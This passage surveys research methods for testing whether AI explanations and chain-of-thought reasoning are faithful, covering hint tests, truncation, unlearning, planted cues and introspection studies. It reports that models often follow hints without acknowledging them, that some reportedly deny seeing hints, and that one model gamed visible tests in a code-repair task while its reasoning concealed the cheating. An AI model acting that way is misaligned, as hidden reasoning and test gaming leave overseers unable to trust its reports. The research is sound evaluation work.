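For the example sentence, the limits are 0.10 and 0.375, so rescaling raises the score of the ranking with "truly" first from 0.35 to 0.91. Finding the exact limits requires trying every order, which means 720 orders for six words and about 479 million for twelve. Edin and colleagues therefore also use beam search, which builds the orders one word at a time and keeps only the most promising at each step. When five were kept at each step, the search took about a minute on one graphics processor for an input of 100 parts. One dataset of news articles required keeping 1,000 orders at each step.

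Edin and colleagues tested twelve language models and eight explanation methods. On short restaurant and business reviews, the upper limit averaged about 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another, so a score of 0.25 would be close to the best possible for the first and poor for the second. Normalisation changed the ranking of models more than the ranking of explanation methods in nine of ten comparisons. On the news articles, the rankings by comprehensiveness before and after normalisation had a correlation of 0.25 for models and 0.90 for methods. Raw scores therefore seem adequate for choosing between methods on a single model, but Edin and colleagues found eleven studies at leading conferences and journals that had used raw scores to compare models. In such a study, a reported gain in faithfulness could mean only that the new model relies on fewer words.

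Normalisation corrects the scale but doesn't address the other objections. The tester still removes words, and now also has to use those damaged inputs to find the scale's limits. Scores also still differ widely between models. For long reviews, the best method had a normalised comprehensiveness of 0.75 on one model and 0.44 on another. Edin and colleagues suspect that the second model fits the explanation methods' simplifying assumptions less well, but they didn't test this.

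### One criterion for many kinds of explanation

Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Methods via Geometric Alignment of Functional Distortions*, propose to replace the separate tests with a single criterion, Generalised Explanation Faithfulness (GEF), which combines existing perturbation-based tests. It measures how well an explanation aligns with the model and requires no threshold. They argue that current practice ignores the geometry of the spaces involved. Both the model and the explanation method transform their inputs in non-linear ways, so the apparent size of a change may be a poor guide to how much it matters. GEF accounts for this with differential geometry, the mathematics of curved spaces.

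They applied GEF to text, images and tables, and to explanations as different as local linear approximations, free-text explanations by language models, and sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal activity into many separate features. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness can't cover that range because they apply only to explanations that select parts of the input. But a common scale doesn't settle what a faithful explanation should show, and ranking "great" against "truly" with a single score still requires choosing how to weight sufficiency against comprehensiveness.

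## How are perturbation tests applied to a language model's written reasoning?

A free-text explanation doesn't select parts of the input for a tester to keep or delete. Testers therefore perturb one of three things:

- the prompt, to see whether the explanation reports the change;
- the written reasoning, to see whether the answer depends on it;
- the model's weights, to see whether the model relied on the knowledge that the reasoning states.

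Researchers can test any explanation by changing the prompt, even if the model wrote the explanation after its answer, but changing the reasoning makes sense only for a chain of thought, which the model writes before its answer. *The Probabilities Also Matter* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "explanatory faithfulness" for the property the first test measures and "causal faithfulness" for the second.

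### Inserting a word into the prompt

In *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (2023), Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues looked for words that change a model's label when inserted into its input, then checked whether the new explanation mentions them. In one example, the model read a description of a man in a black suit playing in a symphony, and judged that the sentence "A tall person in a suit" neither followed from it nor contradicted it. When the researchers inserted "blue" before "suit", the model switched to "contradiction" but explained that "A man is not a tall person." The explanation counts as unfaithful because it doesn't mention "blue".

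The models in this experiment were built on T5-base, a small language model, so the results are now mainly of historical interest. Across three datasets, the search found an unreported insertion of this kind for 31% to 59% of the inputs. Trying more insertions could raise these rates.

An inserted word can also change the label indirectly. Adding "blue" might have made the model give more weight to "tall", and its explanation would then be partly right. Atanasova and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but assume, without testing it, that it is rare. They also tested a free-text version of sufficiency by building a new input from the reasons in the explanation and checking whether the label stayed the same. On a task about which of two sentences violates common sense, the label changed in 23% to 40% of cases.

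Siegel and colleagues found two flaws in the insertion test. A model could pass by copying its whole input into every explanation. The test also ignores the size of the effect. An insertion that raises a label's probability from 49% to 51% can count as important, while one that raises it from 1% to 49% doesn't. Their correlational counterfactual test instead measures whether explanations mention words more often when those words have larger effects:

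CCT = corr(TVD, mention)

Here "mention" is 1 if the explanation contains the inserted word and 0 otherwise. TVD, the total variation distance, is half the sum of the absolute changes in the labels' probabilities. For the invented classifier, which has two labels, it equals the absolute change in score.

Suppose a classifier labels a text "positive" when its score is above 0.6, and two systems, A and B, write explanations of its labels. System A mentions every inserted word that changed the score, while system B mentions every inserted word of praise.

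| Insertion | Score | TVD | New label? | A mentions it | B mentions it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "great" into "A film I saw" | 0.50 to 0.80 | 0.30 | yes | yes | yes |
| "truly" into "Great film" | 0.80 to 0.95 | 0.15 | no | yes | no |
| "great" into "I love this film" | 0.80 to 0.80 | 0 | no | no | yes |
| "long" into "Great film" | 0.80 to 0.80 | 0 | no | no | no |

Both writers pass the original test because both mention the only insertion that changed the label. A writer who copied out the whole review would also pass. The correlation is 0.90 for A and 0.30 for B. It is undefined for the writer who copies the review, because that writer mentions every insertion and so the mentions never vary.

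*Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025) proposes a simpler version, phi-CCT, which correlates mentions with whether the label changed. Phi-CCT predicts most of the variation in the original score, but it would give both A and B a score of 0.58 because it ignores the effect of "truly".

The largest Llama 2 model, released by Meta in 2023, seemed more faithful on different tasks depending on the test. When an inserted word changed the model's answer, its explanation left out that word in 24% of cases on common-sense questions and 29% on pairs of sentences, which favors the questions. But the correlation between a word's effect on the answer and its mention in the explanation was 0.08 for the questions and 0.41 for the sentence pairs, which favors the pairs. The model's explanations on the common-sense questions were wordy and repeated much of the question, so they mentioned inserted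 words whether or not those words had any effect.

The original test can also give a misleadingly high score when few insertions change the answer. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) applies both tests to models that take images as well as text. In its version of the original test, an example fails only if the answer changes and the explanation doesn't mention the edit. If 5 edits in 100 change the answer and the explanations mention none of them, the score is still 0.95. The paper therefore also reports how often explanations mention the edits that changed the answer, which would be 0% in this example.

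### One trial of a hint test

In a hint test, researchers add to the prompt a cue that points to a particular answer. In an influential 2023 version by Turpin and colleagues, the cue was a pattern in the worked examples before the question. According to *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023), the model's answers followed the pattern, but its reasoning gave other grounds and never mentioned the pattern.

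Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, set out the steps of a trial:

1. Ask a multiple-choice question and record the model's reasoning and answer. Suppose it answers B.
2. Pick one of the other options at random, say C, and add a hint such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C."
3. Ask again and record the new reasoning and answer.
4. Keep the trial only if the new answer is C.
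5. Have a judge, usually another language model, decide whether the new reasoning acknowledges the hint. If it does, the trial counts as faithful, and otherwise as unfaithful.

If 30 of 100 answers switch to the hinted option and the model acknowledges the hint in 6 of those 30, the faithfulness rate is 20%. The other 70 questions don't count. Two models' rates may be based on different questions, because each model is scored only on those where its own answer switched to the hinted option. A tester also has to rule out switches that would have happened without the hint. Making the model always choose the most probable next token removes random variation between runs, although adding any sentence to the prompt might still change the answer.

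Zaman and Srivastava tested three small models with three kinds of hint. By this measure, at least 80% of the cases in which a hint swayed the model were unfaithful. The share was close to 100% when the hint was in the question's metadata or consisted of black squares marking the suggested answer.

Models trained to reason at length acknowledge hints more often, though still unevenly. In 2025 tests by Chen and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints 39% of the time, according to Young's *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026). Young tested 12 open-weight reasoning models in February and March 2026 on 498 questions with five types of hint. The models switched to the hinted answer in about a third of the roughly 30,000 hinted runs. In 69.7% of these cases, the strictest of three judges found that the reasoning treated the hint as a reason for the answer, while another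 judge put the figure at 82.6% for the same responses.

The strictest judge's rates ranged from 40% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 90% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. They also varied by type of hint, from 35.5% for hints that appealed to consistency to 79% for hints Young labels "unethical". The rate was 54% for hints that appealed to the model's deference to other people's opinions. A single rate for a model therefore depends partly on which hints the tester chose and how many of them worked.

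### What silence about a hint shows

If a model switches its answer because of a hint and doesn't say so, its explanation leaves out something that affected the answer. The reasons it does give may still be true. For example, the invented classifier scores "Great film" at 0.80, and adding "truly" raises the score to 0.95. If the cut-off for "positive" is 0.9, the explanation "because of 'great'" fails the test because it doesn't mention "truly", but the score does depend on "great".

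Zaman and Srivastava distinguish unfaithful explanations from incomplete ones. They argue that any short account of a large computation has to leave things out. But some omissions matter more than others. A reader who doesn't know about the professor's opinion, for example, can't tell that the model would have answered B without it.

A false statement about the hint is stronger evidence against the explanation than an omission. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes earlier findings that some reasoning models denied seeing any hint when they had used one. A hint test that records only whether the model acknowledged the hint puts denials and omissions in the same category.

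A model can mention a hint without explaining its answer faithfully. The hint test only examines cases where the hint changed the model's answer, so a model that mentioned every hint, including those it ignored, would get a perfect score. Siegel and colleagues found the same weakness in the insertion test. A tester could check for it by comparing how often the model mentions hints that changed its answer with how often it mentions hints that didn't.

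To find out whether silence reflects incompleteness, Zaman and Srivastava generated 128 responses to each hinted question and calculated

faithful@k = average of [1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)]

where *n* is the number of responses that switched to the hinted answer, *c* is how many of those acknowledged the hint, and C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. The result is the chance that at least one of *k* responses acknowledges the hint. For the professor's opinion, it reached almost 0.9 for Gemma 3 4B at *k* = 16, but stayed below 0.5 for the other two small models. For hints in metadata or black squares, more attempts made little difference.

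Zaman and Srivastava take the rise as a sign of incompleteness, but faithful@16 can be high even when few responses mention the hint. If each response had an independent 13% chance of mentioning it, the chance of at least one mention in 16 would be 89%. Someone using the model usually reads one response, so 13% would be the more relevant figure. Zaman and Srivastava reply that chance alone would make the curves rise for every type of hint. However, a 0.5% chance per response would give only 8% at *k* = 16, so the flat curves may reflect rarer mentions.

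Their other evidence comes from causal mediation analysis, which splits the hint's effect into two parts. Let *x* be the question and *c* the original reasoning, and let *x*ₕ and *c*ₕ be the question with the hint and the reasoning written in response to it. If *p* is the probability of the hinted answer, then

direct effect = average of [*p*(*x*ₕ, *c*) − *p*(*x*, *c*)]

indirect effect = average of [*p*(*x*, *c*ₕ) − *p*(*x*, *c*)]

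Suppose the probability of C is 0.10 at baseline, 0.30 when only the hint is added, and 0.40 when only the reasoning is swapped. The direct effect is 0.20, and the indirect effect, which acts through the reasoning, is 0.30. When the hint was a professor's opinion, Zaman and Srivastava found an indirect effect above zero for all three small models on every dataset, even though the reasoning didn't mention the hint.

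This is good evidence that the reasoning affected the answer, but it doesn't show that the reasoning stated why the model favoured C. Text that argues for C without giving that reason will also raise the probability of C. Part of the effect may be the model copying its answer from the text, since Lanham and colleagues note that a chain of thought almost always states the answer in its final steps. The judge was also unreliable, since only 36% of the acknowledgements it reported were real, although two of the study's other checks gave similar results on cases where the reasoning contained none of the hint's words.

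### Changing the written reasoning

Lanham and colleagues tested whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning by altering that reasoning. They used a 175-billion-parameter model and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. Two of their four tests, truncating the reasoning and inserting mistakes into it, check whether the answer was already fixed before the reasoning was complete. The other two each look for a different problem.

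| Test | What the tester does | Warning sign | Result in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truncation | Cuts the reasoning short and asks for the answer | The answer stays the same, so the model may have settled on it before finishing the reasoning | The reasoning changed over 60% of answers on algebra problems, but under 10% on three sets of science questions |
| Inserted mistake | Puts an error in one sentence and has the model continue from there | The answer stays the same, so the model may be ignoring the text | The tasks came out in nearly the same order as under truncation |
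| Paraphrase | Has another model reword the start of the reasoning | Accuracy falls, so the exact wording may carry hidden information | Accuracy hardly changed on almost all tasks |
| Filler tokens | Replaces the reasoning with rows of dots | Accuracy is higher than with no reasoning, so the model may be doing useful work that it doesn't write down | Accuracy didn't rise, and fell slightly on some tasks |

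One algebra problem stated that 30% of a population own a television and that 24% of those owners have at least four. The correct answer, the share of the population with at least four, is 7.2%. After the researchers changed 24% to 20% in the model's written reasoning, the model calculated 6%, which wasn't one of the options, and chose 4.67%. The changed answer shows that the model was using the text. But it could just as easily have chosen 7.2%, which is slightly closer to 6%, and the test would then have counted it as ignoring its reasoning even though it had followed the inserted mistake.

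An unchanged answer after truncation is ambiguous for a different reason. If a tester removes the final multiplication, the model still has 30% and 24% in the question and may be able to multiply them without writing anything down. Its answer would then stay the same whether it never used the written calculation or had relied on it and redid it unwritten. The same problem arises in the example sentence, where "love" keeps the score up after a tester deletes "great".

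In the best-known finding from these tests, reasoning changed the answers of a 13-billion-parameter model more often than those of a 175-billion-parameter model on seven of eight tasks. Lanham and colleagues conclude that larger models often produce less faithful reasoning. But a more capable model is also more likely to reach the answer without help, so its answers could change less often even if its written steps matched its internal ones. Lanham and colleagues also say that reasoning written after the model has settled on an answer can still be faithful. The result is good evidence that the larger model depended less on its written reasoning, but it only weakly supports the claim that this reasoning misdescribed how the model worked.

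A model's answers can depend on its written reasoning without being much more accurate for it. On a set of logic questions, reasoning raised accuracy by only one percentage point, yet truncating it affected the answers more than on any other task except algebra.

The conclusion of a filler test also depends on how the tester scores it. Lanham and colleagues tested whether the extra computation improved accuracy. Zaman and Srivastava replace the reasoning with a single ellipsis and count the reasoning as unfaithful if the answer stays the same. Under their scoring, a model that can solve the problem without written reasoning fails, as it can under truncation.

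*When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) requires the model to answer from the explanation alone, with "unknown" as an option. The explanation is then edited as little as possible so that it supports a different answer, and the model answers again. Without the original input, the model has less other information to base its answer on. But any careful reader should answer according to the edited text, so a changed answer shows what the explanation implies rather than how the model reached its original answer.

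Lanham and colleagues acknowledge that they can't say how much to rely on each of their tests without another way to learn the model's real reasoning. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) report in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* that these tests often do no better than chance at distinguishing faithful explanations from unfaithful ones.

### Unlearning a reasoning step

Deleting a sentence from the reasoning doesn't delete the knowledge behind it. Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, therefore try to remove that knowledge from the model's weights. Their method, FUR, has four steps:

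1. Record the model's answer to a question without reasoning, then its chain of thought and its answer with reasoning. Continue only if the two answers agree.
2. Split the chain of thought into sentences.
3. For each sentence, train a separate copy of the model to find that sentence less probable.
4. Ask each copy for the answer without any written reasoning. If any copy gives a new answer, the chain of thought counts as faithful.

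*Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026), which reuses the method, gives the training loss as

L = (2/β) × average of log[1 + (π(*y* | *x*) / π₀(*y* | *x*))^β]

where *y* is the sentence, *x* is the text before it, π₀ is the original model's probability, π is the altered copy's probability, and β is a setting. The loss falls as the copy finds the sentence less probable. A penalty keeps the copy's predictions on other reasoning steps close to the original's.

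Tutek and colleagues tested four small models from 2023 and 2024 on four sets of questions. Unlearning changed the answer for 22% to 71% of the chains of thought. Inserting a mistake into the text changed the answer for 16% to 65%. It was less effective than unlearning in 12 of the 16 comparisons. This fits their concern that a model can reconstruct information that the tester has removed only from the text.

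An answer can stay unchanged for at least three reasons: the unlearning failed, the model has another valid way to reach the answer, or the written reasoning is unfaithful. Tutek and colleagues therefore treat the rate of changed answers as a lower bound on how often the reasoning is faithful, provided that each change came from removing the intended knowledge.

They checked this by asking each altered copy unrelated questions from the same dataset. Between 95% and 99.5% of the answers stayed the same, and accuracy on a general knowledge test hardly changed. But a chain of thought has about five sentences, and it counts as faithful if the answer changes for any one of them. For Llama 3 8B on one dataset, 4.3% of unrelated answers changed. At that rate, five independent chances would produce at least one changed answer about 20% of the time, compared with the 31% that FUR reported. For Phi-3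 on another dataset, the same calculation gives about 2.5%, compared with 39%. This estimate is rough, since some of the "unrelated" questions may depend on the removed knowledge, but it makes the Phi-3 result more convincing than the Llama 3 result.

Requiring the two answers to agree also excludes every case where writing out the reasoning changed the answer. In those cases, truncation gives its clearest evidence that the answer depends on the written reasoning, so the two tests partly cover different questions.

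### Measuring the flow of information

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, propose measures that don't need a new hint or edit for each task. They treat the prompt *P*, the chain of thought *C* and the answer *A* as points on a route. If the reasoning is faithful, information that affects the answer should go from *P* through *C* to *A*, without a shortcut from *P* to *A*. This leads to three requirements:

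- **Sufficiency:** the reasoning should be enough to determine the answer. The measure is the entropy H(*A* | *C*), which is how uncertain a separate model remains about the answer after reading only the reasoning. (This is different from sufficiency in *ERASER*, the fall in the score when only the rationale is left.)
- **Completeness:** once the reasoning is known, the prompt should add almost no information about the answer. One measure, KL-DE, blocks the model's access to the prompt while it answers and records how far the probabilities of the answers move.
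- **Necessity:** the answer should depend on the reasoning. A similar measure, KL-Nec, blocks access to the reasoning instead, so a larger change is better.

Jia and colleagues also measure completeness and necessity with gradients. Let *g*ₜ be how strongly the answer responds to a tiny change in the internal representation of token *t*, which is a word or part of a word. Then

Grad-DE = sum of *g*ₜ over the prompt / sum of *g*ₜ over all tokens

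Grad-Nec = sum of *g*ₜ over the reasoning / sum of *g*ₜ over all tokens

A low Grad-DE suggests that the model takes little directly from the prompt, and a high Grad-Nec suggests that it relies on the reasoning. Both also depend on how long the reasoning is. If every token had the same gradient, Grad-Nec would be about 0.5 for a 100-token prompt with 100 tokens of reasoning, and about 0.9 for the same prompt with 900 tokens of reasoning. A model could therefore improve its result just by writing longer reasoning.

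To validate the measures, Jia and colleagues compared two reasoning models on difficult science questions where a hint had changed the answer. Four language models judged whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint's influence, which it did in 89.4% of cases for Qwen3-8B and 54.3% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B. Qwen3-8B also did better on the entropy and gradient measures. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B did better on KL-Nec, so Jia and colleagues consider that measure unreliable on its own. They also found that KL-DE becomes erratic when the model is almost certain of its answer.

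The validation compared only two models, so a measure unrelated to faithfulness would have had an even chance of ranking them correctly. The validation also used acknowledgement of a hint as its standard, so it shows that the measures agree with a hint test, whose own link to faithfulness is disputed.

Their training experiments test the measures in more varied ways. In one, Gemma 3 4B learned to repair faulty programs and earned a reward for passing tests it could see. It often cheated by listing the expected outputs instead of fixing the program. After ordinary training, its reasoning almost never revealed the cheating. After training with any of three modified methods, designed to make the answer depend more on the reasoning, the model revealed it much more often, and the entropy and gradient measures also improved. This supports the measures on a task without hints. However, one of the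 three methods lets only the reasoning tokens contribute directly to the weight updates, so its design would partly explain an improvement in gradient measures.

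## Does the explanation recover an answer that is known in advance?

Jia and colleagues had to validate their measures against a hint test because nobody knew how the models reached their answers. White-box tests avoid this problem by comparing an explanation with what the tester already knows about how the model reaches its answers.

The term "white-box" can be confusing because it also refers to having access to a model's internals. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) uses it that way to describe explanation methods, although its benchmark is also a white-box test in the sense used here.

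### Transparent tasks and transparent models

Lyu and colleagues describe two sources of known answers. One is the transparent task, in which the tester controls which parts of the data carry information about the label, so an accurate model must have used those parts. In 2018, for example, Poerner, Schütze and Roth used hybrid documents in which only one sentence was relevant to the label. A faithful explanation should point to that sentence. Other testers train models to count and compare digits, where the task determines which digits matter.

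A transparent model is one that people can read directly, such as a small decision tree or a logistic regression. The tester applies the explanation method as if the model were opaque, then checks the result against the model's structure. But even a very simple model may not provide a single answer to check against. Suppose a model calculates 2*a* + *b*, and the input has *a* = 0.1 and *b* = 3. *a* has the larger weight, but *b* contributes 3 of the total 3.2. The tester has to decide which of these facts the importance scores should match.

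### Planting a cue in ordinary data

Hybrid documents and digit counting are unlike the tasks people use models for. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, start from real data and change it so that a model has to use a feature they chose. For beer reviews, the procedure was:

1. Scramble the labels, so that nothing in the original text predicts them.
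2. Plant a cue that predicts the new labels. In "positive" reviews, every article ("a", "an" or "the") becomes "the", and in "negative" reviews it becomes "a".
3. Train a model on the altered reviews and check that it is accurate.
4. Explain the model's outputs and measure how much of the explanation falls on the articles.

Scrambling the labels makes the answer known in advance. If there are two possible labels, and each example keeps its original label with probability *r* and otherwise gets the other one, a model that ignores the cue (here, the articles) can't be expected to exceed an accuracy of max(*r*, 1 − *r*). With *r* = 0.5 the limit is 50%, so a model that is 97% accurate must be using the articles.

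Attention weights failed this test. Only articles predicted the label, but they made up 7.9% of the words and received just 8.6% of the attention. Over 11 training runs, they received an average of 10.3% of the attention.

Zhou and colleagues also planted cues in photographs of birds, such as a watermark, a blurred area or a shift in colour. They trained 100 networks and kept the 70% that were over 95% accurate. On these they tested the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, GradCAM, LIME and SHAP. A faithful map should put nearly all of its score on the area where the cue could appear. SHAP did best, with an average of 69%, but that area covered 40% of the image on average, so a random map would have reached about 40%.

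Rationale models, which select some words and predict from those alone, did much better, and nearly all of them selected the articles almost perfectly. Zhou and colleagues then made the task harder by adding decoys. In one half of each review the articles still matched the label, while in the other half they were all "a" or all "the", chosen at random. The models were still over 97% accurate, but some of their rationales left out real cues and included decoys. A reader of those rationales would wrongly conclude that the decoys had influenced the output.

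An explanation may also need to show that something is missing. If only positive photographs have a watermark, a network can label a photograph negative because it has none. The maps often highlighted a watermark better than the place where one was missing. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, report a similar gap inside GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model. They made known edits to sentences and checked whether importance scores for the model's internal features picked out the change. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the result was 0.792 for inserted sentiment and 0.520 for deleted sentiment.

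### Cues made of two words

*Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) keeps the original labels and adds 20% more examples, containing invented words whose presence determines the label. The model still has to learn the ordinary task, as a deployed model would, but when the invented words appear it can use them as a shortcut.

Two checks establish that the model relies on the cue. The model must be close to 100% accurate on a test set in which every example contains the cue, and a model trained on the original data must do no better than chance on the same test set. Both conditions held, as models trained with the shortcut scored at least 99.7% on these test sets and models trained on the original data scored 50%.

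Bastings and colleagues planted three kinds of cue: a single word, a word that counts only if a second word is also present, and a pair of words whose order determines the label. The table shows precision for short film reviews, which is the share of top-ranked words that belonged to the cue, based on the top word for the single-word cue and the top two for the others. An LSTM is an older type of network than BERT and processes words in sequence.

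| Explanation method | BERT: one word | BERT: word in context | BERT: ordered pair | LSTM: one word | LSTM: word in context | LSTM: ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient (length) | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Gradient × Input | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| LIME | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 |

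The gradient was the best method for BERT and the worst for the LSTM. For the LSTM, all four methods almost always found the cue when it was a single word, but when the cue was a pair of words, the gradient usually found only one of them. A tester who had tried only the single-word cue would have approved all four methods.

Small choices within a method mattered as much as the choice of method. A word's gradient is a list of numbers, one for each dimension of its internal representation, and the first row of the table uses the Euclidean length of that vector. Averaging the numbers instead cut BERT's precision on the single word from 0.99 to about 0.4. For Integrated Gradients, a baseline made of padding symbols gave a precision of 0.79 on the single word but only 0.14 on the ordered pair. A result from this test therefore applies only to the configuration tested, and a claim that "Integrated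 Gradients failed" needs to specify the baseline.

### Whether the model used anything else

A planted cue is a valid answer only if the model depends on it, and some earlier tests didn't ensure this. Zhou and colleagues re-examined a 2020 test by Adebayo and colleagues in which the background of each photograph always matched its label, "dog" or "bird". The original test counted the background as the correct explanation because the network was accurate from the background alone. But Zhou and colleagues found that a network trained on those photographs could be accurate from the background alone, the animal alone, or both, so a map that highlighted the animal could have been right.

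They raise a similar objection to an early image benchmark, *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang, 2019). It concluded that some methods are especially prone to highlighting unimportant features. They point out that if both the object and the background predict the label, a network can use the background and ignore the object, so a low score for the object isn't necessarily a mistake.

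Scrambling the labels removes this second way to reach high accuracy. The test by Bastings and colleagues is less conclusive, because ordinary words still predict the label in most of the training data. They repeated it with cues that contradicted the original label and got very similar results, so the cue clearly overrides the other words. Even so, "wonderful" could raise the model's score a little without changing the label, and an explanation would then be correct to give it a small score. Precision mostly doesn't penalize this because it considers only the top-ranked words, but a measure that required the cue to receive the entire score would.

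### A known rule can leave the scores open

We know the invented classifier's whole rule, so we can be certain that only "truly", "great" and "love" affect the score. But the leave-one-out scores rank "truly" first, while the Shapley values calculated earlier rank "great" and "love" first. To grade these rankings, a tester has to turn the rule into an answer key, and several ways of doing so are reasonable.

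| Answer key | Leave-one-out | Shapley |
|---|---|---|
| The three words in the rule should receive the whole score | 100% | 100% |
| The top three words should be the three in the rule | 60% on average, because five words tie at zero | 100% |
| Deleting the top word should change the output | Yes | No |

The first key doesn't distinguish the two methods, the second favours Shapley values and the third favours leave-one-out.

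This dispute does not arise for the cues that Bastings and colleagues planted. Their two-word cues work only when both words are present, so deleting either word removes the cue, and an exact leave-one-out score and an exact Shapley value would both rank the pair at the top. None of the cues has two words that can substitute for each other, as "great" and "love" can. A method could therefore pass all three tests and still mishandle such redundancy.

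Zhou and colleagues found that the correct answer is less definite when the labels are only partly scrambled. When *r* is above 0.5, both the cue and the original picture help predict the label, and they note that there is no standard definition of how to divide the score between the two. If Shapley values are the standard, the cue's share for a perfect classifier must be at least 1.5 − *r*. With *r* = 0.8, any share from 70% to 100% is acceptable. Several methods fell outside even this wide range, but someone who rejects the Shapley axioms could reasonably reject the range too.

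For methods that satisfy completeness and linearity, *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* also proves that any two different sets of scores can belong to two models that behave identically around the input. So knowing exactly how a model behaves near an input isn't enough to determine the scores such a method should give.

### Language models with known decision weights

The right scores are much less controversial for a simple additive rule, because each part contributes the same amount whatever the others are. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to follow such rules and then asked the models to report them. Each rule belonged to one of 100 fictional decision-makers. "Macbeth", for instance, chose between flats that differed in five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height, and each attribute had a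 random weight from −100 to 100. The models saw 50 choices by each character but never the weights.

The researchers used each model's new choices to estimate the weights it had learned. These estimates correlated with the intended weights at 0.84 and 0.87. In separate conversations, they asked each model how heavily it was weighing each attribute. The table shows the correlation between the weights each model reported and the weights estimated from its choices.

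| | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, before it learned the characters' choices | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After learning the choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After further training on accurate reports about other characters | 0.74 | 0.75 |

Common sense can't explain the accurate reports, since the weights were random and the original models couldn't predict them. The models also couldn't infer the weights from their own choices, because no choices appeared in the conversation. The further training also improved reports of weights that nobody had planted. For decisions about new characters, the correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for the smaller model.

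A report can match the weights without coming from the process that makes the decision. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) points out that training might have stored a fact such as "Macbeth dislikes high ceilings", which the model recalls when asked. Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and don't claim that the models introspect.

In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) tried to separate accurate reports from reports that share a cause with the decision. They repeated the experiment on the open Qwen3 models. All sizes learned to choose well, but only the largest, with 32 billion parameters, showed signs of learning to report its new weights. Even in this model, good choices did not guarantee accurate reports. At an early checkpoint in a separate training run, its choices matched the intended weights at 0.82, but its reports matched its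 choices at only 0.25. By a later checkpoint the figures were 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained it to report anything.

The researchers then taught each checkpoint new characters, giving 32 pairs of models, and measured which of the newly trained weights mattered for choosing and which for reporting. The similarity between the two patterns averaged 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the inaccurate ones. This is some evidence that accurate reports draw on the same internal processes as the decisions. But all the accurate reporters came from the later checkpoint and all the inaccurate ones from the earlier, so the gap might reflect some other difference between the checkpoints. The measure also uses Integrated Gradients, another explanation method, to identify which weights matter, so it depends on that method being faithful.

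*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) reports a less favourable result from a different kind of known answer. It altered the internal computation of eight open models and asked each whether anything had changed. None did better than chance. The information was available inside the models, since a simple classifier reading the same activations was right 75% to 95.8% of the time, and a model trained for the task became almost perfect. Reporting a preference learned over thousands of examples is a different ability from noticing a momentary alteration, so success at one is little evidence of success at the other.

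Some studies take the known answer from another explanation method. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained models to describe their own internal features and compared the descriptions with the results of existing interpretability techniques. A good match shows that a model can reproduce what those techniques find, which is useful if asking the model takes less compute. But if a technique is wrong, a description that repeats its mistake is counted as correct.

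### Planted rules, with true and false explanations

Zhong and colleagues planted rules that depend on combinations of facts. They trained 720 copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, to make yes-or-no decisions from ten fields of information, such as a car's colour and horsepower. Each copy followed its own random decision tree, which used one to four of the fields. A third learned to add a true explanation after the answer, a third learned to add a false one that named only irrelevant fields, and the rest were not trained to explain their answers.

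A stronger language model received ten of a copy's decisions and the output of one explanation method, then wrote a guess at the rule the copy was following. Another model applied that rule to 90 new cases. The table shows how often its predictions matched the copy's decisions.

| Information added to the ten decisions | Copies with no explanation training | Copies trained to explain truly | Copies trained to explain falsely |
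|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The copy's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Gradient | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Relevance patching (RelP), a related method | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

These percentages measure predictive power. Because the rule is known, it is also possible to check more directly whether the guessed rule names the right fields. For copies without explanation training, RelP raised the score for naming the right fields from 61.6% to 78.4%, but accuracy by only 4.7 points. Knowing which fields matter isn't enough to predict a decision if the exact thresholds are unknown. With trees that used four fields, every method that relied on a language model to infer the rule was only 57% to 61% accurate.

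Zhong and colleagues argue that if most methods fail in such a simple setting, they are unlikely to succeed at harder real-world audits. Their argument is reasonable when a method fails because it can't identify what drives a decision. But a method can also fail because of how the tester planted the rule. For example, the sparse autoencoders were ready-made for Gemma 2, so they may have lacked features for a rule that copies of the model learned later.

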